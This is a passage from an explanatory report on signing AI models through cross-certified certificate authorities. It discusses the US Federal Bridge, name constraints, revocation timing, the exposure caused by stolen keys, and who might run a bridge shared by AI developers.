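Inhibiting policy mapping also helps protect the verifier itself from attack. *Updates to X.509 Policy Validation* (Benjamin, 2024) describes a chain in which every authority maps each of two policies to both itself and the other. Under the 2008 procedure, the software's record of the policies doubles with each certificate, so a chain of 30 certificates would produce about a billion entries at the last level and could overwhelm the hospital's server. Benjamin's replacement procedure gives the same answers with a record that grows only in proportion to the input. Software that still uses the 2008 procedure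 is at risk from any certified authority whose certificate limits neither policy mapping nor path length, even if that certificate has name constraints.

Policies do little against someone who has stolen B's key, because the thief can write Hardware into a forged certificate. They are more useful before a theft, because they let A refuse to vouch for signers whose keys are easy to steal.

### Key uses and dates

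The cross-certificate also has a field that lists the permitted uses of B's key. The field must permit signing certificates, or the certificate path fails validation. A should leave out permission to sign other data, so that correctly written software rejects a model signed directly with B's root key.

A second field, extended key usage, lists what a key may be used for, such as code signing, email or identifying a web server. The 2008 standard doesn't define a purpose for signing models, but any organisation may define one. Suppose the hospital accepts any name under xray.example and doesn't check the purpose. Someone who breaks into the X-ray developer's website could then sign models with the web server's key, which is probably much easier to steal than a signing key in secure hardware.

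A can put the model-signing purpose in the cross-certificate, but the standard procedure has no step that applies it to the certificates that B issues. The hospital's software is safer if it requires that purpose in the signer's own certificate. This stops a thief who has only the web server's key, but not one who has B's root key and can issue a certificate with the right purpose.

The cross-certificate's validity dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key if a server never receives notice of the theft. Suppose a thief copies B's key on the day A issues the cross-certificate, and the hospital's offline server never receives a revocation list. The server can accept forgeries only until the cross-certificate expires, whether that is 90 days or ten years later. The thief can't extend this period by putting later dates in the forged certificates, because every certificate in the path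 has to be current.

When the cross-certificate expires, genuine models stop passing too. By default, the software tests the path against today's date, so if A forgets to renew the cross-certificate, the hospital will reject an X-ray model it accepted the day before. Staff would need to bring the offline server a new cross-certificate every 90 days, and they could bring the latest revocation lists at the same time.

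### Limits that software may ignore

Apart from the dates, these limits are all in extensions, which are optional fields that not all software supports. An issuer can mark an extension as critical, in which case software that doesn't recognise it or can't process its contents must reject the certificate. Software may ignore a non-critical extension that it doesn't recognise.

Suppose A restricts B to names under xray.example but doesn't mark the restriction as critical. If the hospital has an old verifier that doesn't support name constraints, the verifier ignores the restriction and accepts the cross-certificate, so a thief with B's key can forge models in any developer's name. If A marks the restriction as critical, the same verifier rejects everything under B, including the genuine X-ray model. The hospital has to update its software before it can use the model, but it isn't exposed to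 the forgeries.

Cooper and colleagues set different rules for each extension:

| Limit | Must the issuer mark it critical? | Must software support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | Yes | Yes |
| Names | Yes | Yes for directory names; recommended for domain names, email, web and IP addresses |
| Inhibiting policy mapping | Yes | Recommended |
| Policy mapping | Recommended | Recommended |
| Key usage | Recommended | Yes |
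| Extended key usage | Issuer's choice | Yes |

Directory names are structured entries such as country, organisation and department. The standard does not require software to process limits on domain names or email addresses, which model signers are more likely to use. Software that cannot process limits on domain names has to reject any path in which a critical limit of this kind is followed by a certificate containing a domain name.

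Software may ignore a limit in a root's own certificate, even one marked critical, because the checking procedure starts from the root's name and public key and doesn't require software to use anything else in that certificate. So if the hospital installed root B directly, its software might ignore a name constraint in B's certificate. Some software lets administrators set permitted names for a trust anchor, but the standard doesn't require this. A cross-certificate is part of the path, so software that follows the standard must either apply a critical name constraint in it or reject the names it can't check.

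## Bridge authorities and the US Federal Bridge

Two developers that want to check each other's models need two cross-certificates, one in each direction. For n developers the total is n(n − 1), because each authority has to certify all the others. The developers can slow this growth by setting up a bridge authority. The bridge and each developer's authority certify each other, so the total is 2n.

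| Developers | Certificates without a bridge | Certificates with a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 |

If a 21st developer joined the group of 20, it would need 40 new certificates without a bridge and two with one.

Issuing a certificate takes little effort, but before certifying authority B, authority A should find out how B protects its keys and checks its signers. Afterwards, A has to renew the certificate, and revoke it if B's key is stolen. In a group of 20 without a bridge, the other 19 authorities would each have to revoke B's certificate, and the customers of the last one to act would stay exposed the longest. With a bridge, one revocation by the bridge is enough, provided that verifiers receive it.

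### Why a bridge is not a root

To check the X-ray model through a bridge, the hospital's software follows a path with one more authority than before:

root A → bridge → root B → B1 → release.xray.example

The hospital's trust anchor is still root A. The hospital doesn't install the bridge's key, and its software accepts the bridge only because A has certified it. At a clinic that trusts only root B, the software follows the reverse path, from B through the bridge to A. If the bridge shut down, the hospital could still check A's models and the clinic could still check B's. The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *Federal Public Key Infrastructure Bridge Application Process Overview* (2017) calls bridges "trust hubs" and warns that users aren't meant to treat them as trust anchors.

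A developer gives up some control by joining a bridge. In a direct cross-certificate, A chooses which names B may certify. The bridge makes that choice for its members, and any limit that A writes into its certificate for the bridge applies to every developer on the other side. A can exclude names under a.example, which stops all the others from signing as A. But if A permitted only xray.example, it would shut out every developer except the X-ray developer.

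A bridge also means that policies are mapped twice. A might map its Strict policy to the bridge's Medium Hardware level, which the bridge would then map to B's Hardware policy. A direct cross-certificate can have a zero in the field that inhibits further mapping. In a certificate for a bridge, a zero would make the hospital's software ignore the bridge's mapping, so a hospital that insists on Strict would reject the X-ray model. The usual value in a certificate for a bridge is one, according to the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the Federal Bridge Certification Authority* (2024), which allows the bridge's mapping but none after it. If the path runs through a second bridge, the value may have to be two.

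### The US Federal Bridge

The US Federal Bridge Certification Authority has used this layout for more than two decades. Its written policy goes back to at least September 2002. Two years later, the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy For The Federal Bridge Certification Authority (FBCA)* (2004) replaced that version, with changes to help the Department of Defense and the State of Illinois join. The Policy Authority is a committee of federal agencies that sets the rules and decides who joins, and a separate Management Authority runs the equipment. (PKI stands for public key infrastructure, a system of authorities and the certificates they issue.)

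The bridge's members use certificates mainly for identity cards, logins, signed documents and encrypted email, not for AI models. *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration* (2026), from the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, lists 11 members to which the bridge planned to issue new cross-certificates in 2026. Six are companies, two are government bodies (the Department of Defense and the patent office), and three are other bridges. If 11 authorities all certified each other directly, they would need 110 certificates.

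Most federal agencies' software starts from a root called the Federal Common Policy CA, which has certified the bridge. Suppose an agency wants to check an identity card from the US Senate. The Senate's authority has its certificate from WidePoint, a company that belongs to the bridge, so the path is:

Federal Common Policy CA → Federal Bridge → WidePoint's root → Senate's authority → card

The bridge's policy is now at version 3.9, according to the GSA's *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*. The details below come from version 3.6, dated October 2024. Judging by their titles, the three changes since then cover matters such as background checks, PIN resets and the publication of certificate files, so the main rules on membership and stolen keys are probably the same.

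The Federal PKI Policy Authority defines six levels of assurance, which serve as the common scale for policy mapping:

| Level | Intended use | Signer's key must be in hardware? | Audit at least | Emergency revocation list within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | Low risk of malicious activity | No | Not required | No limit |
| Basic | Some risk, but no major consequences | No | Every two years | 24 hours |
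| Medium | Moderate risk | No | Every year | 18 hours |
| PIV-I Card Authentication | Moderate risk, for example contactless cards | Yes | Every year | 18 hours |
| Medium Hardware | High risk | Yes | Every year | 18 hours |
| High | High risk, governments only | Yes | Every year | 6 hours |

If the X-ray developer kept its signing key in secure hardware, the Medium Hardware level would be the natural match. It has a variant for devices, which lets an automated system use the key without a person unlocking it each time. Model developers would probably want this variant, since they often sign as part of an automated release process.

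US federal, state, local and tribal authorities can apply to join the Federal Bridge, as can foreign governments, companies and non-profit organisations. But the Policy Authority admits outsiders only when this benefits the federal government.

### How a new member joins

If the X-ray developer applied to cross-certify with the Federal Bridge so that federal hospitals could check its signatures, it would follow the process in the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *FBCA Cross-Certification Evaluation Framework* (2024).

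The developer would first need a sponsor, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, to sign a letter supporting its business case. The case must name the federal systems that would use the certificates and describe the community the developer serves. The developer must also show that it can afford the risks of running an authority. The Policy Authority's staff check all this before they accept a full application.

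With the application, the developer submits its certificate policy, a diagram of its authorities, sample certificates and a recent letter from an independent auditor. The auditor has to confirm that the developer's detailed procedures fulfil its policy and that its staff follow those procedures. The bridge's staff can ask how the auditor is qualified, or how the developer will fix any faults the auditor found. Under the bridge's policy, the auditor can't have helped to write the procedures.

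Next, the developer fills in a table, called a mapping matrix, that compares its policy requirements with the bridge's. The staff check it, a working group reviews the result, and the Policy Authority approves it or asks for changes. If the developer wants cross-certificates in both directions, it also has to judge whether the bridge's policy meets its own standards.

The technical test takes place on a copy of the federal system. The developer builds test authorities, exchanges cross-certificates with the test bridge, and shows that software can find and validate paths to its signers. The two sides also agree on limits for the real cross-certificates, including name constraints. The developer may have to apply again if it fails three times or if testing lasts more than a year.

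The Policy Authority then votes. It can still refuse a developer that has passed every stage, but it must give reasons. After a favourable vote, both sides sign a memorandum of agreement that sets out their duties and the approved policy mappings. The developer can send a certificate request to the bridge's operator only after the memorandum is signed. The operator checks every field by hand before issuing the cross-certificate. The developer checks it again, and both sides publish it.

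### Comparing policies year after year

Policy comparison is probably the hardest of these stages to automate. The bridge's policy is more than 120 pages long, and another organisation may describe the same safeguard in different words or achieve the same result in a different way. The Policy Authority acknowledges that its evaluation is partly subjective.

The bridge has sometimes changed its own rules as a result. The Certificate Policy Working Group's *Omnibus Policy Issues Raised During the CertiPath Mapping* (2006) proposed amendments after a comparison with CertiPath, a company that runs its own bridge. The group proposed more changes in *SAFE Harmonization Policy Change Recommendations* (2007) after meeting the policy team of another bridge, SAFE.

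After a member joins, the Policy Authority reviews it each year to check that its policy and operations still fit the mappings in its cross-certificate. WidePoint changed its policy in 2019, 2020 and 2021 to address comments from these reviews, according to its published revision history (WidePoint, 2025). In 2024 it jumped from version 1.3.3 to 3.5 to match the bridge's numbering.

Without a bridge, 20 AI developers would need 380 such comparisons if each judged all the others. With a bridge, they would need 20, or 40 if every developer also judged the bridge. But the developers would depend on the quality of the bridge's reviews. The Federal PKI Policy Authority warns non-federal members that its review is no substitute for their own.

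### When a thief steals a member's key

If the key of a member's authority is stolen, the member must immediately inform the Policy Authority and anyone it knows to be distributing the authority's certificate. It must request revocation within one hour of confirming the theft. A suspected break-in also counts as an incident, and the member must report it to the Policy Authority within 24 hours, with a first analysis of how to remedy it. The operator must then revoke the cross-certificate, publish an emergency revocation list "as soon as feasible" and notify all the other members. The table's deadlines of 6 to 24 hours apply to the members' own revocation lists, not to the bridge's.

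The member also has to generate new keys and get a new cross-certificate. For each certificate issued with the old key since the suspected theft, it must either confirm that the certificate was proper or revoke it. After dealing with the incident, it reports what happened, who was affected and which certificates were issued wrongly.

The Policy Authority can order the operator to revoke a cross-certificate at any time, and a designated official of the member can request it. In an emergency, the operator's staff can revoke the certificate before the Policy Authority meets, with the approval of a Policy Authority co-chair or a co-chair's designee. The Policy Authority reviews the decision afterwards.

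Other members can't force the bridge to revoke a certificate. If A thinks the bridge is reacting too slowly to a theft at B, A can revoke the certificate it issued to the bridge without permission. But that cuts A's customers off from every other member, not just B. A could restore most of those connections by issuing the bridge a new certificate that excludes B's names.

The one-hour limit starts when the member confirms the theft, so it doesn't help during the days or weeks before anyone notices. Verifiers also have to fetch the emergency list, and the Policy Authority leaves it to them to decide how often to check. The policy allows up to 35 days between routine lists from an authority that is kept offline and certifies almost only other authorities, as a bridge does. If the hospital downloaded such a list the day before the revocation, its software might not look for another for more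 than a month.

A member can also have trouble producing the list. IdenTrust (2025), one of the 11 members, reported publishing a revocation list 70 minutes after the four-hour deadline. Its list-generating software didn't immediately recognise a bulk revocation, so someone had to create the list manually. No users reported problems, but an authority may well need to revoke many certificates at once after a theft, so members should test bulk revocation in advance.

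### Bridges that connect to other bridges

CertiPath's bridge is one of the three that belong to the Federal Bridge. It has its own policy authority and certificate policy, and its members need an annual third-party audit and periodic recertification (CertiPath, 2025). CertiPath gave members until their 2026 recertification to adopt new rules on recovering keys. In 2014, STRAC, a regional council in Texas, based the first version of its policy on the Federal Bridge's policy and changed only certain sections (STRAC, 2025).

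When one bridge certifies another, it relies on the other's admission process. The Federal PKI Policy Authority examines how an applicant bridge selects and supervises its members, and requires the bridge's auditor to confirm that it has a current audit letter for each one. CertiPath members therefore don't have to apply to the Federal Bridge individually. An applicant bridge must have at least two members with independent authorities.

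The rules on conflicts of interest have become less strict. In 2017 the Federal PKI Policy Authority wrote that no organisation should operate both a bridge and a certificate authority that belongs to it. Since 2024 an applicant may do both if its governance documents show how it limits the conflict. AI developers would have good reason to prefer the older rule, because a company that ran the bridge could delay a competitor's admission or be slow to revoke its own certificate.

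### What a bridge costs

Joining is slow, since the technical test alone can take up to a year, and members have continuing expenses. Under the 2017 rules, an applicant bridge must pay for its own test system and maintain it after admission to try out changes. For a small AI developer, the annual audits might be a greater obstacle than the technology.

Bridges also make paths longer and harder to follow. The Federal PKI Policy Authority therefore forbids members to create more than one intentional path from any of their authorities to the bridge, except for temporary duplicates while an authority renews a certificate or replaces a key. The rule prevents loops and makes it less likely that a thief still has a second path after a revocation.

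Software can trace the connections by following web addresses inside the certificates. The GSA uses this method to map the whole federal system every week, as it explains in *FPKI Ecosystem Changes*.

But the method fails when a member publishes its certificates in the wrong form. The Certificate Policy Working Group's *Clarifications on Public Repository Requirements* (2025) reports that certificate files in a text encoding, rather than the required binary one, had recently caused problems between systems. This could happen even with valid certificates. Some systems also need administrators to install intermediate certificates by hand, and not all of them check for revocation.

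The bridge's own key is a valuable target because so many members depend on it. The Policy Authority requires the key to be kept in secure hardware and requires more than one person to use it. Replacing the key is a large job even when nobody has stolen it. In August 2026 the Federal Bridge began moving from a 2048-bit key to a stronger 4096-bit one. The plan in *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration* was to create the new key on 27 August, issue 11 new cross-certificates by 4 September, and revoke the old ones by 27 November. The Federal Common Policy CA would then revoke its certificate for the old bridge by the end of November.

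During the three-month overlap, paths through both keys would work, giving federal agencies and other verifiers time to update their software. The GSA advised them to install the new certificates, then mark the old bridge certificate and the certificates leading from the bridge back to the federal root as untrusted, to keep software from building unintended paths. IdenTrust alerted its customers to the change in *Action Required for Federal Bridge Cross-Certification Certificates*. After a theft, the members and verifiers would have to do the same work without the overlap, because the thief could use the old key for as long as verifiers accepted it.

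## A bridge between AI developers and what each stolen key could forge

AI developers could build their own bridge from the standards that the Federal Bridge uses. The hypothetical design below has five members, A to E. A makes the transcription model, and B is the X-ray developer.

### The design

Each developer keeps its root offline and runs two lower authorities for daily work. One certifies the keys that sign public releases, and the other certifies the keys that sign checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during and after training. The X-ray developer's release authority is B1, as before, and its checkpoint authority is B2.

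The bridge and each root certify each other, which takes ten cross-certificates. The bridge's certificate for root B permits only names under release.xray.example, so other developers' customers can check B's releases but will reject anything signed under a checkpoint name. The Federal PKI Policy Authority limits the Federal Bridge's members in a similar way.

These are the limits in the certificates that matter to the hospital, which trusts root A:

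| Certificate | Permitted names | Excluded names | Further authorities allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root A → bridge | Any | a.example | 2 |
| Bridge → root B | release.xray.example | – | 1 |
| Root B → B1 | release.xray.example | – | 0 |
| Root B → B2 | checkpoint.xray.example | – | 0 |

Members' names must not overlap. Suppose D were a subsidiary of A and signed as release.d.a.example. If the bridge permitted A to use every name under a.example, a thief with A's root key could sign as D. *Memorandum for Multi-Domain Public Key Infrastructure Interoperability* (Shimaoka et al., 2008), a guide to connecting separate authorities, warns bridge operators about such conflicts. It also advises members of a bridge not to certify each other directly, which would leave a second path open after a revocation.

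The bridge could certify B1 instead of root B, since the Federal Bridge lets each member choose which of its authorities to connect. A thief with root B's key could then deceive only B's customers. But B would need a new cross-certificate whenever it replaced B1. If a thief stole B1's key, B could revoke B1 for its customers but would have to ask the bridge to revoke it for other developers' customers. The design here certifies the root so that B can revoke its own release authority for everyone at once, although this means a stolen root key does more harm.

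### Checking a model from another developer

Before using the X-ray model, hospital staff write two rules into the hospital's software. The first requires anything installed as an X-ray model to have a signature from release.xray.example. IBM asks users of its Granite models to make a similar check. The second requires the certification path for any name outside a.example to pass through the bridge's key.

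Neither rule is part of the standard procedure for checking a path, though Cooper and colleagues allow software to add its own limits. The staff also need a reliable source for the name release.xray.example, because a wrong name in the first rule would make the hospital accept the wrong signer. The bridge could publish a signed list of its members and their names.

When a new version of the X-ray model arrives, the software does the following:

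1. It looks up the rule for X-ray models and compares the required name with the one in the signer's certificate.
2. It builds the path root A → bridge → root B → B1 → release.xray.example.
3. It confirms that the bridge's key is in the path, as the second rule requires.
4. It checks each certificate's signature, dates and limits. The signer's name is outside a.example and under release.xray.example, so it passes.
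5. It consults four revocation lists. Root A's list covers the bridge, the bridge's covers root B, root B's covers B1, and B1's covers the signer.
6. It checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files and compares the results.

B can put most of the certificates in the signature bundle, because the path from the bridge to the signer is the same for every other developer's customers. Only A's customers need the certificate from root A to the bridge, so the hospital would get it from A along with root A itself.

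The fifth step is the most likely to cause trouble in normal operation, because strict software will reject a genuine model if one of the four lists is missing or out of date. Shimaoka and colleagues suggest storing copies of cross-certificates and revocation information in cases where a delay would be serious.

### Why checkpoints have their own keys

A developer may save a checkpoint every few hours during training but publish a model only a few times a year. Automated jobs on the training machines have to be able to sign the checkpoints, which makes the checkpoint key harder to protect than a key used only for releases. If the same key signed both, someone who broke into a training machine could sign public releases.

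If the developer uses separate keys, someone who steals the checkpoint key can deceive only the developer's own machines. The hospital would reject the signature because the name is wrong, and the bridge's name constraint would also block the certification path.

This protection depends on root B limiting B2 to checkpoint names. Without that limit, a thief who stole B2's key could certify a new signer as release.xray.example. The path root A → bridge → root B → B2 → release.xray.example would pass every check, because the bridge's certificate limits the names but doesn't specify which of B's authorities may certify them.

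Even with the right limits, a thief can do harm indirectly by altering a checkpoint and signing it with the stolen checkpoint key. If the developer's release team accepts the checkpoint, packages it and signs it with the genuine release key, every customer will accept the altered model. CoSAI recommends two signed statements, one after training and one at publication, but they don't prevent this attack if the thief can forge the first. To detect the change, the release team would need another record of the final checkpoint's hash, such as one the training team saves on a separate system when training ends.

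### Counting what a thief can forge

To compare arrangements, count the pairs of a developer's name and a verifier that a thief can deceive. A pair counts if the thief can sign a model in that developer's name and get that verifier to accept it. Then multiply by the time until the verifier stops accepting the forgeries:

exposure = number of pairs × days until withdrawal

If the time differs between verifiers, work out each group separately and add the results.

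Suppose each of the five developers has 1,000 verifiers, for a total of 5,000, and every verifier accepts models from all five developers when it can check them. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and only the ratios between the results matter.

If the five domains are isolated, a thief with root B's key can forge only B's name, and only to B's 1,000 verifiers, for a total of 1,000 name-verifier pairs. NVIDIA is in roughly this position today, since users check its models against its own certificate.

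With a bridge that applies name constraints, the other developers' verifiers also accept signatures in B's name. The thief can still forge signatures only in that name, but all 5,000 verifiers would accept them, which gives 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 name-verifier pairs.

If the bridge has no name constraints and the verifiers have no rule about the route, the thief can use root B's key to certify a signer under any of the five names. All 5,000 verifiers will accept that signer, which gives 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 pairs of a name and a verifier. If all five developers shared a single root and a thief stole its key, the number would be the same.

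A thief who steals only B's release signing key can't certify new signers. The count is 1,000 pairs in isolated domains and 5,000 in all other arrangements.

| Stolen key | Isolated domains | Bridge with name constraints | Bridge without them | One shared root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's release signing key | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Root B | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | – |
| Bridge | – | 20,000 | 25,000 | – |
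| Shared root | – | – | – | 25,000 |

Partition and name constraints limit whose models a thief can forge, but cross-certification increases the number of verifiers the thief can deceive. A developer would be mistaken to join the bridge for security alone, because a thief who stole its root key could then deceive five times as many verifiers as before. The benefit of joining is that 4,000 more verifiers can check the developer's genuine models.

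The count of 5,000 pairs for root B depends on the rule about the route. B's own customers trust root B directly, and the bridge's name constraints don't apply to a path that never reaches the bridge. Without the rule, a thief could use root B to certify a false release.a.example, and B's customers would accept it as developer A. The thief could do this for four names at 1,000 verifiers, which would add 4,000 pairs and bring the total to 9,000.

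Name constraints also work only if the verifiers' software enforces them, and two sources from 2019 disagree about whether web browsers did. Tweedale (2019), in *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA*, wrote that modern browsers strictly enforced limits on domain names, but *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) cites a finding that Firefox was the only major browser to check them. The latter relies on earlier research, so it may have been out of date.

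Model verifiers use different software from browsers, and some of it may be no better than the worst browsers at enforcing name constraints. If 10% of the 5,000 verifiers ignored the constraints, a thief with root B's key could forge one name to 4,500 verifiers and up to five names to the other 500. That comes to as many as 4,500 + 2,500 = 7,000 pairs.

Few verifiers would want models from all five developers. If each used models from its own developer and one other, with the second choices spread evenly, a stolen root B would expose 1,000 pairs among B's customers and about 1,000 among the other developers' customers, while a stolen shared root would expose 10,000. The hospital can limit its exposure by writing rules only for the developers whose models it runs.

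In other ways, the count is too low, because a verifier may be a single clinic or a model hub with millions of users. CoSAI wants hubs to check signatures before they offer models for download. A forgery can also spread under a second developer's name. If C adapted a forged copy of B's model and published the result, C's signature would be genuine, and customers who had never heard of B would install a model built on the forgery.

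### If a thief steals the bridge's key

Name constraints in the certificates the bridge issues don't restrain someone who has stolen the bridge's key, because the thief can issue new certificates without them. The limits in each root's certificate for the bridge still hold. Root A's certificate excludes names under a.example, and the thief can't alter a certificate that root A signed.

At the hospital, the thief can therefore forge models from B, C, D and E, but not A's transcription model. Likewise, the other developers' customers are safe only from forgeries of their own developer's models. The total is 5 groups × 1,000 verifiers × 4 names = 20,000 pairs. If the roots left out this exclusion, the total would be 25,000, as bad as a stolen shared root.

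The 5,000 pairs that make up the difference are likely to matter most, since customers probably use their own developer's models more than anyone else's. The exclusion only requires each root to add one line to one certificate.

Recovery is also easier than with a shared root. Each of the five roots revokes its certificate for the bridge, and nobody has to replace a trust anchor. The hospital can still check A's models but can't check the X-ray model until the bridge has a new key and the members have exchanged ten new cross-certificates with it.

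However, all five roots have to revoke the bridge's certificate. Suppose verifiers under four of the roots stop accepting the bridge after 2 days and those under the fifth after 10. The exposure is 4,000 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 10) = 72,000 pair-days, and more than half falls on the slowest developer's customers. The members could reduce this delay by agreeing beforehand to revoke as soon as the bridge's operator or any two members report a theft.

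### Compared with installing every root

The hospital could check models from all five developers without a bridge by installing the five roots and limiting each to its own developer's names. *RFC 5937* (Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) describes how software can do this. The software takes the limits from the trust anchor and applies them before it checks the first certificate in the path. If the hospital's software supports this, a thief with root B's key can forge only B's name.

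If all 5,000 verifiers did the same, a stolen root B would expose 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 pairs, the same number as with the bridge. The bridge therefore doesn't reduce the scope of a forgery, and it adds another key that could be stolen.

Shimaoka and colleagues call such a local list the simplest method, and in 2008 it was also the most common. It needs no cross-certificates and no search for complicated paths. Its drawback is the work of maintaining it. The 5,000 verifiers would have to install 25,000 roots between them, against 5,000 with a bridge, and each would have to install another whenever a developer joined or replaced its root. With a bridge, existing verifiers don't install any new keys when a developer joins. (They still have to write a rule for the new developer's models, so some work remains.)

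If the developers exchanged lists of trusted authorities instead of cross-certifying, they would still have the administrative work. A European study considered having member states swap lists of accredited authorities in this way. Galexia judged the approach technically simple but found that it kept the administrative burden of cross-certification.

The bridge can also withdraw trust in one place. If a thief steals root B's key and the hospital has installed root B, someone at the hospital has to learn of the theft and remove the root. Shimaoka and colleagues suggest that the authority announce a theft by web page or press release. With a bridge, the other developers' customers learn of the theft from the bridge's next revocation list, but B's own customers still have to remove root B by hand.

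To see how much this is worth, suppose that verifiers take 30 days to replace a root by hand and 2 days to act on a revocation. These figures are invented too. A stolen root B then gives:

- with five installed roots, 5,000 × 30 = 150,000 pair-days;
- with the bridge, 1,000 × 30 + 4,000 × 2 = 38,000 pair-days.

A fair comparison must also include the chance that a thief steals the bridge's key. Suppose that every authority's key has a 1% chance of theft each year. Multiplying each theft's exposure by its chance and adding the results gives an expected exposure for each arrangement:

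| Arrangement | Most pairs from one theft | Expected pairs a year | Expected pair-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated domains | 1,000 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Five installed roots with name limits | 5,000 | 250 | 7,500 |
| Bridge with name constraints | 20,000 | 450 | 2,300 |
| One shared root | 25,000 | 250 | 7,500 |

For the bridge, the last figure is 2,300, which is 1,900 for the roots (5 × 1% × 38,000) plus 400 for the bridge's own key (1% × 20,000 × 2).

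The bridge is the worst of the four arrangements if we count only pairs, because it has six keys to steal instead of five or one, and most of them can deceive verifiers in every domain. If we also include time, it is much better than the other two arrangements that let customers check all five developers' models. Isolated domains have the lowest exposure, but only because their customers can't check other developers' models.

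The bridge reduces expected exposure only if revocations reach verifiers quickly. If replacing a root by hand takes T days and a revocation takes t days to reach verifiers, the expected exposure is 250T with installed roots and 50T + 400t with the bridge. The bridge is therefore worse than no bridge when t is more than half of T, which is 15 days in this example. The Federal Bridge's 35-day limit between routine revocation lists would be too long for AI developers, who would need new lists perhaps every day.

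A third possibility is a list of roots that one organisation maintains for everyone, which Shimaoka and colleagues call a trust authority. If verifiers fetched the list automatically, the organisation could remove a stolen root for all 5,000 of them at once, including B's own customers. That is better than the bridge when a developer's root is stolen. But someone who could alter the list could add their own root and forge all five names to every verifier, for 25,000 pairs. If the list were signed and the signing key were stolen, the verifiers would have to replace the matching verification key by hand, as they would with a shared root. Developers that trust one organisation that much might reasonably prefer the list, while the bridge suits those that want each customer to keep relying on its own developer's root.

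### When one break-in yields several keys

The expected figures assume that thefts are independent. If each root key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that thieves steal all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The real chance is higher because developers buy from the same suppliers, so the thefts aren't independent.

Suppose all five developers keep their root keys with the same cloud service, which has a 0.1% chance each year of a break-in that lets an attacker use every key. Losing all five roots is then at least ten million times as likely as it would be if the keys were stolen independently. The attacker can sign under all five names, and the name constraints don't help because the attacker controls a genuine certificate authority for each name. The break-in exposes 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 pairs with the bridge and 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 in isolated domains.

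The bridge's own key should therefore be kept on separate equipment from the members' keys. If the bridge and root B shared equipment, one break-in could expose the bridge's 20,000 pairs plus B's name at B's own 1,000 customers, for a total of 21,000 pairs. The Federal PKI Policy Authority allows several authorities to share hardware if they have comparable security controls and the equipment does nothing else. That may be sensible for authorities within one organisation, but the members of an AI bridge should probably agree that no company will hold more than one of the six keys.

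If all the developers buy their key-storage hardware from one maker, a design flaw in that hardware could affect them all. Similarly, developer B gains little from separating B1 and B2 if one administrator's account controls both.

Shared software is a more familiar route. The attacks on Axios and TanStack that put OpenAI's signing keys at risk came through packages that many other companies use. In a draft specification for signing AI models, Sharif mentions another case from March 2026, in which a compromised Python package with 97 million monthly downloads intercepted credentials for AI services. A package like that could reach the release systems of several developers in the same week. It would be less likely to reach their offline roots, so the developers could revoke the stolen signing keys without replacing any trust anchors.

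Signing by login creates other dependencies. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists three login providers for people and four platforms for automated signing. If five developers all used the public service with one login provider each, at least two would share a provider. All five would also share Sigstore's certificate authority, so even with a bridge they would be close to the shared-root arrangement. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes that several login providers confirm the same identity before a verifier accepts it, so that breaking into one isn't enough to impersonate a signer.

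If most verifiers use the same library and a bug makes it skip name constraints, a stolen root B could expose up to 25,000 pairs instead of 5,000. Separate roots don't protect against this, but the bridge could publish test certificates to help catch such bugs.

### Who could run the bridge

Shimaoka and colleagues say that a bridge should be neutral towards its members. They recommend that it be run by either an independent third party that all members accept or a consortium of their representatives. For AI developers, the main candidates are an industry body, a government and a standards foundation.

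Some of the bridge's likely members already meet in CoSAI, an industry body. Its 2025 paper on model signing lists people from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere among its leaders and contributors, and a co-chair of CoSAI's technical committee came from Anthropic. But CoSAI says its work is to share good practice and collaborate on research and product development. To run a bridge, it would need secure premises, independent audits and staff who could revoke a certificate at any hour.

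A government agency may already have all of these. The US Federal Bridge is the obvious candidate, but its rule that outsiders must benefit the federal government could exclude some developers. A developer in another country might also object to giving a US agency the power to cut its models off from most of their potential users. If several governments each ran a bridge, the bridges would have to certify one another, which would lengthen the certification paths and add keys that could be stolen.

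A standards foundation seems the most promising host. OpenSSF maintains the signing format, and Sigstore already shares control of its signing service's root of trust among five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions, according to its *Security model*. A bridge could also have five keyholders, one from each developer or, better, some from outside the industry, and require any three to approve a new cross-certificate. A thief would then have to compromise three people or their devices to issue one.

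Requiring three people slows the response to an emergency. To avoid this delay, the bridge could keep the certificate-signing key offline with the keyholders and give a separate list-signing key to a small team on call. The internet certificate standard allows this because it lets an authority name a different issuer for its revocation lists. Someone who stole the list-signing key could hide a revocation or block genuine models, but couldn't certify a false developer. The members would have to test this arrangement first, because some verifiers may not support lists from a separate issuer.

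Competing developers have reasons to cooperate, because they use one another's published models and their customers have less to set up if they can check every supplier's models the same way. But a developer with a stolen key would have to tell its rivals within hours, when it might have preferred to replace the key quietly. And if the members ran the bridge themselves, they would have to decide whether to revoke a competitor's certificate on incomplete evidence. Revoking too soon would make other developers' customers reject that competitor's genuine models, while waiting would leave those customers exposed to forged ones. Fixed rules, such as automatic revocation at the affected developer's request, would settle some cases, but not the hard ones in which the developer denies that its key was stolen.

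A consortium of large developers could also keep smaller ones out by setting costly audit requirements. An outside operator with published admission rules would make this harder.

Developers of different sizes would also bring different risks. Suppose that A has 4,600 verifiers and the other four have 100 each. A thief with root B's key can deceive 100 verifiers if the domains are isolated, but 5,000 through the bridge, and 92% of those are A's customers. A therefore has reason to insist that B keep its keys in secure hardware and pass regular audits. A can also leave the bridge more easily than B can. If A revokes its certificate for the bridge, its customers can still check A's own models, but B loses 4,600 of the 5,000 verifiers that could check its releases. A would therefore probably get most of what it wanted in negotiations over the rules.

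## What happened when cross-certified authorities failed

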